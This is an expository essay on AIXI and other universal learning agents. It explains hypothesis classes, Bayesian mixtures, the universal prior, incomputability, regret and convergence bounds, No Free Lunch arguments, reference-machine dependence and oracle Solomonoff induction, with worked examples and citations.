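# World models and hypothesis classes in AIXI and other universal learning agents

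## Universal learning agents and what a rich hypothesis class is

A universal learning agent is a mathematical model of a learner that starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every computer program as a possible description of its world, gives shorter programs more credence, and chooses actions using the predictions of the programs that still fit its experience. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* by combining two older theories. He took sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world, and added Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies those probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI. According to *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg,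 2008), its main use until then had been as a theoretical tool for studying very capable machines. It still has that role in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which treats universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) offers AIXI, an agent that nobody can build, as a candidate statement of the problem of general intelligence that ignores limits on computing power. Stating a problem can be hard even without those limits. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because the rules define the problem completely, but driving a car would not, because it is hard to state exactly what problem a driver has to solve. A large part of defining AIXI is specifying which worlds the agent considers possible.

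### The loop of actions and percepts

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards may be rare: an agent learning chess might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over its lifetime, though whether such a number can represent a goal is a separate question.

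Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, and connects them by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The history is therefore the agent's only evidence, and the environment can affect the agent's reasoning only through percepts.

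Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Hutter drops this assumption, as does Leike (2016) in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, so the next percept may depend on any past event. The complete history serves as the state, and no state ever repeats because the history keeps getting longer.

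Legg uses two examples to distinguish this setting from plain prediction. Forecasting the paths of the planets does not affect the planets, so a wrong forecast does not change the data that follow. Solomonoff's theory covers problems of this kind. AIXI extends it to problems like chess, where a player's moves change the game.

### The hypothesis class and the Bayesian mixture

A hypothesis, in this theory, is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to percepts, given whatever actions the agent takes. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives some prior probability, however small. Before it has seen anything, and at every moment after, the agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture: the average of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its current probability. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture, ξ, as a weighted sum:

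$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \cdot \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

The sum runs over every hypothesis ν in the class, and $w(\nu)$ is its prior weight, which must be positive. The percepts and actions are those of the first *t* cycles, for any *t*. The bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent takes.

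A small example without actions shows how the weights change. Suppose the agent observes a sequence of zeros and ones that begins 0101, and considers three hypotheses. The first, with prior weight 1/2, is that the sequence alternates, starting with 0. The second is that every symbol is 0, and the third is that the symbols come from a fair coin; each of these has prior weight 1/4. After each symbol, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

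| Seen so far | Alternating | All zeros | Fair coin | Mixture's probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 5/14 |
| 01 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 010 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 1/34 |
| 0101 | 32/33 | 0 | 1/33 | 65/66 |

The second symbol permanently rules out the all-zeros hypothesis. No data can rule out the fair coin, since it can produce any sequence, but it assigns each symbol only half the probability that the alternating hypothesis does. After four symbols, the coin's probability relative to the alternating hypothesis has fallen by a factor of 16, and the alternating hypothesis has a posterior probability of 32/33.

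The mixture assigned the actual sequence of four symbols a total probability of 33/64, while the alternating hypothesis alone assigned it 1. The mixture's probability had to be at least 1/2, because the alternating hypothesis enters the sum with weight 1/2 and the other terms can only add to it. In general, for every hypothesis ν in its class, a mixture assigns any sequence at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that ν assigns it. This property is called dominance, and many proofs about universal learners start from it.

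Now suppose the sequence repeats 011 forever. The second symbol rules out the all-zeros hypothesis and the third rules out the alternating one, which leaves all the weight on the coin. The agent will then predict every later symbol at even odds, even though the pattern is simple. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its class never contained the true source. A learning problem is called realizable when the class does contain the true world. Leike bases his thesis on the assumption that the data come from an unknown source that belongs to a known, countable class.

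Realizability is a strong assumption because it requires the class to contain the true probability distribution over the agent's percepts. *World model*, a reference page from agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), treats the purpose of a world model as predicting the outcomes of candidate actions. It proposes that any useful definition should let the model be wrong to some degree, since an agent typically could not represent its world perfectly. One way to make realizability plausible is to enlarge the class until it contains every pattern a computer could produce.

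### Weighing every program

An agent that admits every program needs a prior over infinitely many hypotheses, and equal weights will not do, because they could not add up to a finite total. The usual solution measures simplicity by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

*U* is the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language chosen for measuring length, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program *p*. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million random digits almost certainly have no description shorter than themselves. Changing the reference machine changes *K* by at most a constant that does not grow with the string, because any universal machine can run a fixed-length translator for any other. This constant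 is not guaranteed to be small.

To get from lengths to probabilities, imagine feeding the reference machine a tape of fair coin flips. The chance that the flips happen to spell out a particular program of ten bits is one in 1,024, and in general a program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Provided no valid program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one. This is the universal prior: every program gets a weight, and the weight halves with each added bit. The probability that the machine's output starts with the string *x* is then the combined weight of all the programs whose output does:

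$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation. Prediction with this mixture is called Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can compute them.

Programs have an awkward habit that coins and alternating sequences lack. Some print a few symbols and then run on for ever in silence. Take a program that prints 01 and gets stuck. It gives probability 1 to the beginning 01, but probability 0 to 010 and 0 to 011, so one unit of probability has gone missing between the second symbol and the third. Such a program defines a semimeasure. Leike gives the exact conditions: a semimeasure ν assigns at most 1 to the empty string, and for every string *x* it satisfies

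$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

where *a* ranges over the possible next symbols. If both conditions hold with equality throughout, ν is an ordinary probability measure. The shortfall is the probability that output stops. A theorist can remove it by rescaling the probabilities at each step, a procedure named after Solomonoff, but cannot simply leave the faulty programs out, since no general procedure can tell which programs will go on printing for ever. Listing every program, faulty ones included, is easy. Leike uses the correspondence between programs of this kind and the "lower semicomputable" semimeasures, meaning those whose values a computer can approach from below, to list all of them in one sequence.

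AIXI's class is the version of this for an agent that acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the class of all lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures. "Conditional" means that the probabilities depend on the agent's actions, and "chronological" means that a percept cannot depend on later actions. The paper describes these as the most general environments "in some arguable sense", and gives that as the reason theorists treat AIXI as a gold standard for a single learning agent.

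### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the agent as a single formula. Let $e_i$ be the percept of cycle *i*, and $r_i$ the reward it contains. In cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

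The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights, under the universal prior, of a set *Q* of programs, each a candidate for the environment. *Q* holds the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, make the reference machine print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. These percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so any program that contradicts the history contributes nothing. The agent learns only by excluding programs in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the process to an idealised scientist who begins by allowing every possible environment and narrows the set as data come in. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

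The large bracket holds the sum of rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums over percepts alternate with maximisations over actions, and this alternation is how the agent plans. At the last cycle, the agent would take whichever action looked best given everything it had seen. One cycle earlier, it averages over the percepts that might come, assuming it will respond to each with the best action, and so on back to the present. The outermost "arg max" returns the action with the highest expected future reward.

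Because of the order of these operations, AIXI gives up immediate reward for information when its mixture implies that the information will bring a larger reward later. It needs no added bonus for curiosity. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers in each cycle. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 1 in one possible world and always gives 0 in another, and the agent considers the two worlds equally likely. With one cycle left, the agent should pull the left lever, because 0.6 is more than the expected 0.5 from the right. With two cycles left, pulling the left lever twice gives 1.2. Pulling the right lever first gives an expected 0.5 and reveals which world is real. The agent then gets either 1 from the right lever or 0.6 from the left, an average of 0.8. The expected total is 1.3, so the agent should pull the right lever first. However, this calculation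 is only as good as the weights the agent assigns to the possible worlds.

The more recent *A Model-Free Universal AI* first builds the mixture ξ and then defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. Under this definition AIXI looks much like any Bayesian planner, and an agent that plans with three hypotheses would satisfy the same equation. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) lists four conditions for calling an agent AIXI: the hypotheses form a universal class of computable or semicomputable environments, the prior weights them by simplicity, predictions come from the mixture over that class, and the agent chooses its policy by expected future reward under the mixture. Only the universal class and the simplicity prior distinguish AIXI from the planner with three hypotheses.

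### Why no computer can run it

The formula needs the combined weight of all programs that print a given list of percepts. A computer can approximate this by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the list. The total rises towards the true value, but the computer can never establish how far it still has to go. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the right percept on the next one, and by Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, no general method can decide in advance whether it will. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, except that the estimates approach the true value from above. The computer can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but no general method can confirm that it has found the shortest.

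In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, which would mean that some program could make a series of guesses about AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, though without indicating that it had settled. Leike proved that AIXI does not meet even this standard, which is weaker than computability. If two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates of their values can keep switching order forever, so the guesses may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and Leike showed that such approximations are limit-computable.

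Convergence in the limit is of little practical use without a bound on how long it takes. Hutter had earlier proposed AIXItl, a restricted version of AIXI, which he presents as superior to any other agent with computation time *t* and program length *l*. AIXItl's own computation time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and when *l* is 300 bits, $2^l$ already exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. AIXI therefore remains a theoretical definition, and arguments about its hypothesis class concern what an ideal learner would believe.

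### What a program that models experience contains

A program in AIXI's class only has to turn actions into percepts, so it could be a long table. But the prior favours short programs, and for an agent with a camera in a world like ours, a short program would probably have to contain something like physics. Hutter (2009) works out what else it would have to contain in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He writes about choosing between theories in cosmology, but his analysis applies to any hypothesis about an observer's experience.

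He argues that a perfect simulation of the universe gives an observer no predictions unless it also specifies the observer's position. His extreme case is the string formed by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1 10 11 100 101...). A tiny program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe. The string is useless for prediction because specifying our location in it takes as many bits as writing out the recording. A complete theory therefore specifies the initial conditions, the laws by which the state evolves, the observer's location, any random noise, and the observer's powers of perception.

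Formally the theory is a pair of programs. Program *q* holds the starting state and the laws, and prints the universe. Program *s* reads that universe and extracts the sequence of observations that a particular observer would have, so it contains both the location and the rule that turns states of the world into percepts. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest sum

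$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

Because the lengths add, shortening one part can make up for lengthening the other. A geocentric model of the planets describes what astronomers on Earth see more or less directly, so *s* can be short. A heliocentric model needs an extra change of coordinates in *s*, and it is preferred only if the gain from simpler laws or better predictions outweighs that added length.

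Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to specify an observer's location. There have been some $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars, so an index that singles out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. For the physics, he guesses that a naive program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. Nobody has written this program, but even at the shorter length, the location would take less than one per cent as many bits as the laws, so specifying where the observer is adds little to the description of a large, orderly world.

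Noise can add far more bits. If a theory gives the actual observations probability *P*, then specifying them takes a further $|\log_2 P|$ bits. Hutter's example is a string of bits that looks random but is the beginning of π in binary. The fair-coin theory has a very short program but needs one further bit for every digit. A program that computes π is somewhat longer but needs no further bits, so it gives a shorter total description once the string is long enough.

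He also describes a single short program that generates every computable universe by running all programs in turn, one step of each at a time. The complete theory is longer than ordinary physics by a constant, because locating the observer now requires specifying which universe the observer is in, and that amounts to stating the laws again.

His observer is a camera, which does not act. A program for AIXI would also need a rule for how the agent's actions change the simulated world, and it would have to extract both the observation and the reward from that world.

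The ontology of a world model is the set of kinds of things it uses to describe the world, such as particles, people or rooms. According to Hutter's 2012 overview, any ontology in AIXI is implicit in the programs, and the theory doesn't require a program to have separate parts for laws, location and a rule for percepts. The paper on theories of everything goes further and calls all ontologies above the level of the bit string "pure 'imagination'". If two programs print the same percepts, AIXI distinguishes them only by their lengths, whatever goes on inside them.

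### Three senses of richness

"Rich" can refer to the size of a hypothesis class, the expressive power of a single hypothesis, or the detail of what the agent finally learns. Much confusion about AIXI comes from switching between these meanings.

The size of a hypothesis class, meaning the number of worlds to which the agent gives some weight, is by itself a poor guide to how rich the class is. The class of all biased coins whose chance of heads is a rational number is countably infinite, and so is the class of all programs. But an agent that considers only the coins could never learn that the sequence 010101... alternates. It would settle on a fair coin and keep giving each next bit a probability of about one half.

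Programs can express much more than coins can. A single program can carry memory, geometry, chemistry, other animals and a calendar, and its next output may depend on all of them. Even a class with only one member can have this expressive power. If that member were a full simulation of our universe together with an observer's address, the class would contain an enormously detailed world, but it would be useless to an agent who lived anywhere else. AIXI's class is special because it combines unlimited variety with hypotheses of unlimited complexity. The word "rich" is best reserved for how much a class can express.

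The hypothesis class limits how detailed an agent's world model can be, but how detailed it becomes also depends on the agent's history, which its own choices partly determine. Suppose AIXI is in a sealed room where its only percept is a lamp that blinks on and off, whatever it does. The class includes programs that simulate a city around the room, with a power station that feeds the lamp. It also includes a few lines of code that alternate two symbols. Both print the same percepts, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step and the ratio between them stays constant. If the program with the city is a thousand bits longer, its weight stays at $2^{-1000}$ times that of the short one. The agent ends up with a model of a blinking lamp. This is not a failure of learning, since the agent has evidence only about the lamp. In a less confining world, a different policy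 might have opened a door and produced a history that only a program with a city in it could explain.

The literature contains four views on the value of a rich hypothesis class. The first, defended mainly by Hutter, is that an agent should give weight to every program, because it then need only assume that some program could compute its world. Leike's results support a second, more sceptical view, that good prediction does not ensure good action and that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The third view is that AIXI stands outside the world it models, so its class has no place for an agent that is part of the environment. The essay sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* calls for this criticism to be made rigorous within the theory. On the fourth view, a learner may develop an excellent model of the world, but it is doubtful that anyone, including its designers, could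 find the things they care about in that model.

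## The case for treating every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff and Hutter hold that a learner can consider every program and lose little predictive accuracy by doing so, if it averages over hypotheses instead of picking one. Statisticians usually warn against considering too many explanations, because an analyst who tries enough formulas on the same data will find one that fits the past perfectly but fails to predict new data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) is the newest defence of Solomonoff and Hutter's position. Its argument is about pure prediction, in which a learner watches a sequence of symbols, gives a probability for the next one, and never acts.

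### What an extra hypothesis costs

The argument needs a way to score probabilities. Under log loss, a predictor pays $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. A symbol it was certain of costs nothing, a symbol at even odds costs one bit, and a symbol to which it gave a chance of 1 in 1,024 costs ten bits. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to $-\log_2$ of that probability. The regret of a mixture ξ against one of its own hypotheses ν is the mixture's total loss on a sequence *x* minus the total loss of ν. By dominance, $\xi(x)$ is never less than $w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, and three lines then suffice:

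$$\begin{aligned}
\text{regret} &= -\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu(x) \\
&= \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \\
&\le \log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{w(\nu)\,\nu(x)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}
\end{aligned}$$

The bound holds for any sequence *x* of any length, even if an adversary picks the symbols one at a time. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the alternating hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/2, so the mixture loses at most one bit more than that hypothesis does. After 0101, the mixture had lost $\log_2(64/33)$, or about 0.96 bits.

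Under the universal prior, a program of length $\ell$ has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so the regret against it is at most $\ell$ bits. If a program of 100 bits describes the source of the data, the universal mixture loses at most about 100 bits more in total than someone who knew the source from the start. Over a million symbols, that averages at most about a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol. If the source is also deterministic, each symbol to which the mixture gave a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to its loss, so there can be at most about 100 such mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

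The bound also shows that enlarging the class only slightly weakens the guarantees for the hypotheses already in it. Suppose we halve the weight of every hypothesis in a mixture and distribute the freed weight among new hypotheses. The bound on the regret against each old hypothesis rises by one bit, no matter how many new ones we add, and the learner now has a finite bound against each new one.

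### Convergence, and two ways to read it

Suppose now that one of the hypotheses, μ, really does generate the data. Averaged over the sequences μ produces, no predictor can do better than μ at any step, so the mixture's expected excess loss is never negative. Since the total is finite, the excess per step has to shrink towards zero. A stronger result holds too. With probability one according to μ,

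$$\xi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) - \mu(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) \to 0$$

as *t* grows. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives this from dominance and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins: if every event that is possible under μ is also possible under the mixture, the two come to agree. The agreement extends beyond the next symbol. Solomonoff's mixture "merges strongly" with every computable measure, in Leike's terms, which means that its probabilities for the entire future approach the true ones. It is a separate question whether the mixture also picks up a pattern that covers only some of the symbols.

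Sterkenburg distinguishes two readings of these results, one as a claim about the world and the other as a claim about predictors. On the first reading, the learner succeeds if some program could generate the data. That is still an assumption, and it is hard to check. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

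The other reading comes from statistics and treats programs as rival forecasting methods. Any method that a person could write down and follow is presumably an algorithm, so the class of all programs contains every rival the learner could face. The regret bound then limits how much worse the learner can do than any of them, whatever data it receives. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction, which held that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but perhaps one can prove that it succeeds if any method does. The problem therefore does not have to be realizable. The learner may do badly in an incomputable world, but its rivals will do badly too. Most of the later dispute is about how much this comparative guarantee is worth.

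### Why some bias is unavoidable

The bound $\log_2 1/w(\nu)$ is small only for hypotheses with a large weight, and the weights cannot all be large. No Free Lunch theorems make this limit precise. Ebtekar et al. illustrate it with functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. A learner sees three values, $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must guess $f(0)$.

Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f(x)=x$. But 16 values are still open, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for $f(0)$. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on all functions will therefore give each answer a probability of 1/19, just as before seeing any data. One of the functions that fits is

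$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

which gives $f_2(0)=9$.

Family size does not make the straight line a safer choice than $f_2$. A small family is less likely to fit by accident, and this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$. That family looks rigged, but formally the two cases are symmetrical. A learner who starts with the lines does well if the truth is $f(x)=x$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse is true for a learner who starts with those cubics. Low degree is not a general test of simplicity either. Anyone would call the function that rounds each number down to the nearest ten simple, yet low degree is a very poor guide to it.

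Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience cannot justify a preference for straight lines, because the same counting argument applies to that experience. They number every possible function and treat a lifetime of learning problems as one long function from each problem's position to the number of its solution. Learning which problems to expect is then a problem of the original kind. However many problems the learner has solved completely, the long function has equally many continuations for each possible next function.

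Evolution does no better in the toy model. Each creature in an infinite population computes one of the functions from birth, and each day only those that answer correctly survive. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, then after three days of selection the survivors still answer a new question correctly one time in nineteen. Selection here has exactly the same effect as Bayes' rule, and it cannot produce a bias that was missing at the start.

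A rich hypothesis class is therefore not enough for learning. The Bayesian in the example failed even though the class contained every function. The universal prior adds unequal weights, which help only with some functions. Guessing all 19 values at random incurs about 81 bits of log loss, and nearly all the functions have no description much shorter than that, so the regret bound for them allows as much loss as guessing. If the rule $f(x)=x$ has a 15-bit program, its bound is 15 bits.

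*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also supports this case, with a proof that some learners beat chance when problems are distributed according to Solomonoff's prior, though the gain may be small. But the proof assumes that short programs are more likely, which is the point in dispute.

### Every computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it

The universal mixture is incomputable, and no computable substitute can keep its guarantee. In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

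The proof shows how to construct a sequence from any computable predictor. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor gives to each possible next symbol and append a symbol to which it gives one half or less, choosing 0 if there is a tie. The learner with three hypotheses gives a probability of 7/8 to a first symbol of 0, so the sequence begins with 1. That refutes the alternating and all-zeros hypotheses, leaving only the fair coin. Every later step is then a tie, so the sequence is 1000000... The learner will give even odds to every later symbol forever, even though the pattern is obvious.

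In general, the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and a rival that runs the recipe loses nothing, so the predictor's regret against that rival grows without limit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved a version of this result for predictors that name a definite next symbol. Each such predictor is wrong about every symbol of some computable sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have about that complexity itself.

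Adding the predictor that outperformed the mixture is only a temporary fix. The new mixture is also computable, so another predictor will outperform it on some sequence, and each addition increases the computing time.

Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure dominates all the computable measures. Leonid Levin partly avoided this problem by admitting semimeasures, the probability assignments of programs that may stop producing output. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does have members that dominate the whole class, and Solomonoff's mixture is one of them. Both of Putnam's conditions then seem to hold in a weakened form, with "approachable from below" in place of "computable".

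Sterkenburg shows that no program can approach the mixture's predictions from below. A program can approach the mixture's probability for a whole sequence this way, but a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Suppose a program could approach the predictions from below. Another program could then write ones until the rising estimate for another 1 passes one half, write a 0, and start again with ones. Because a program generates this sequence, the mixture should converge to correct predictions on it. But the mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability above one half before each of infinitely many zeros, which is a contradiction. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable.

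Anyone using such a predictor would have to stop refining the approximation in each round and act on the current value. If the stopping rule is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe defeats it.

A defender of the universal class has two replies. First, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one can approximate the mixture by running all programs in parallel and giving each a share of the time that halves with every added bit of length. This method competes with every rival that is both short and fast, though with a slowdown exponential in the rival's length. Second, the sequences that defeat computable learners look contrived. But such a sequence takes about as long to compute as the learner's own predictions, so an opponent with a copy of the learner and similar hardware could produce one.

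### Simple in which language?

The most persistent objection to the universal prior is that the length of a program depends on the reference machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a run of ten zeros. In Python, two lines of code print zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs about six. A learner that measures length in Python will expect another zero. But one could design a universal machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and plain zeros need a longer program. If the difference in length is 20 bits, and no other programs matter, a learner using that machine will give odds of about a million to one that the next symbol is a 1.

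Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the next one will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, the simple forecast is blue.

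The standard reply is that a translator between the two machines has a fixed length, so each of the two mixtures dominates the other. By the same argument as before, their total losses differ by at most the length of the translator on any sequence. The learner with the gruesome machine incurs its 20 bits of loss when the eleventh zero appears, which rules out that hypothesis. It may have similar hypotheses that predict a switch after 100 zeros or after 1,000, but the same constant bounds the total extra loss from all of them. With probability one, the predictions of the two learners will eventually agree on data from any computable source.

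I find this reply correct but not very reassuring, because "eventually" can mean after more data than anyone will collect. Leike and Hutter (2015) quantify the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

On a deterministic sequence, a learner with Solomonoff's prior makes at most *n* errors, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sequence. If that program is longer than *m* bits on the chosen machine, nothing guarantees that the learner will make fewer than *m* errors in the first *m* symbols. This can happen even for a sequence of zeros if the machine is badly chosen.

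Sterkenburg explains why "up to a constant" is less safe than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows. But anyone who already has data has a fixed sequence, for which a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes.

He also doubts that the theory's results depend on simplicity. The proofs of convergence and the regret bound use only dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives every program positive weight. Short programs get better bounds than long ones only because the chosen weights favor them.

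Attempts to single out a natural universal machine have not succeeded. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution he sought does not exist. Hutter suggested requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

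Neth adds that the two usual defences of Solomonoff's theory are incompatible. Its defenders appeal to convergence to answer objections about the choice of machine, and to computable approximations to answer objections about incomputability. But by Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. His example compares a predictor that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip with one that is certain every symbol will be zero. Both are computable, and after a billion zeros their predictions are still as far apart as they were at the start.

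Neth doubts that a physical system can have incomputable beliefs in any useful sense. This is an objection to the view that the approximation is only a calculating aid and the learner's real beliefs are the incomputable ones. Sterkenburg objects that the advice to "approximate the universal mixture" is empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation of some universal machine, with some limits on computation.

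### Letting the machine consult what the observer knows

In their 2026 reply, Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute measure of simplicity. They instead measure how accessible a piece of information is to a particular observer, using the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. This instruction gets shorter when the observer already has more to work with. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it all out, giving a compressed file to someone who can unpack it, giving a one-line download command, or saying "Text of Hamlet" to someone who owns a copy.

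They call everything the observer has the "information vantage point". Formally, the reference machine *U* gets a second read-only tape, the oracle, which holds a string *q* with all of the observer's background information. For an AI program on a networked computer, *q* might be a snapshot of its disks and of the World Wide Web. A short program can then fetch a Python interpreter from *q* and use it, so a learner with access to Python no longer pays for the translator. Oracle Solomonoff induction predicts with

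$$M^q(x) = \text{the probability that } U \text{, given } q \text{ and a random program, prints } x \text{ first}$$

where the random program consists of fair coin flips, as before. If *q* is blank, this is ordinary Solomonoff induction.

The regret theorem compares $M^q$ with a rival predictor $\mu_p$ whose code is *p*. The code may be of any length, and may contain data as well as instructions. Let $M^{p,q}$ be the mixture for a machine that can consult both *p* and *q*. The information that *p* has about the data *x*, beyond what is in *q*, is the number of bits by which access to *p* would reduce the loss:

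$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

The theorem is that, for every *p*, *q* and *x*,

$$\text{loss of } M^q \text{ on } x \;-\; \text{loss of } \mu_p \text{ on } x \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c$$

where *c* depends only on *U*.

The proof is nearly as short as the one for ordinary mixtures. The regret is $\log_2 \mu_p(x)/M^q(x)$. A learner with *p* on its oracle tape can run *p* by means of a short fixed program, so by dominance $M^p(x)$ is at least a constant fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Up to a constant, the regret is therefore at most $\log_2 M^p(x)/M^q(x)$, which one can split in two:

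$$\log_2 \frac{M^p(x)}{M^q(x)} = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} - \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^p(x)}$$

The first term on the right is $MI^q(p:x)$. The other is the information that *q* adds when *p* is already known. This second term cannot be negative by more than a constant, because a program can ignore a tape it doesn't need, so dropping it gives the theorem.

The new bound improves on the older one because it doesn't count irrelevant code. Suppose a rival consists of a short program and an infinite string of random digits. The older bound equals the length of the rival's code, so it is infinite and therefore useless. The new bound stays small because the digits carry no information about the data.

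A second theorem limits how much of the missing information an invented rival can be expected to have. If a procedure of *r* bits produces *p* from *q* and some random numbers, the expected information in *p* about *x* is at most *r* bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that figure by *k* bits is at most $2^{-k}$. A rival that lists next year's sports results would easily beat $M^q$, but nobody has a short procedure for writing it today.

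### Whether this answers the objection

In one respect the objection still applies, but now to the observer's background information. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that when *q* is a finite string, one can build it into the machine, which turns oracle induction into ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different reference machine. An observer whose background information makes grue-like rules easy to state will expect blue emeralds, and the regret theorem holds for that observer too. "Information" is also defined broadly here. If a machine that favors grue-like rules happens to suit the data, its description counts as information about the data, whether its owner had evidence for it or was lucky.

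The choice of *U* also remains to some extent. The paper suggests that people could agree on a machine that is easy to build from ordinary physics and keeps the constants small, and put any other favourite machines in *q*. Leike and Hutter's point about translators seems to apply to this agreement too.

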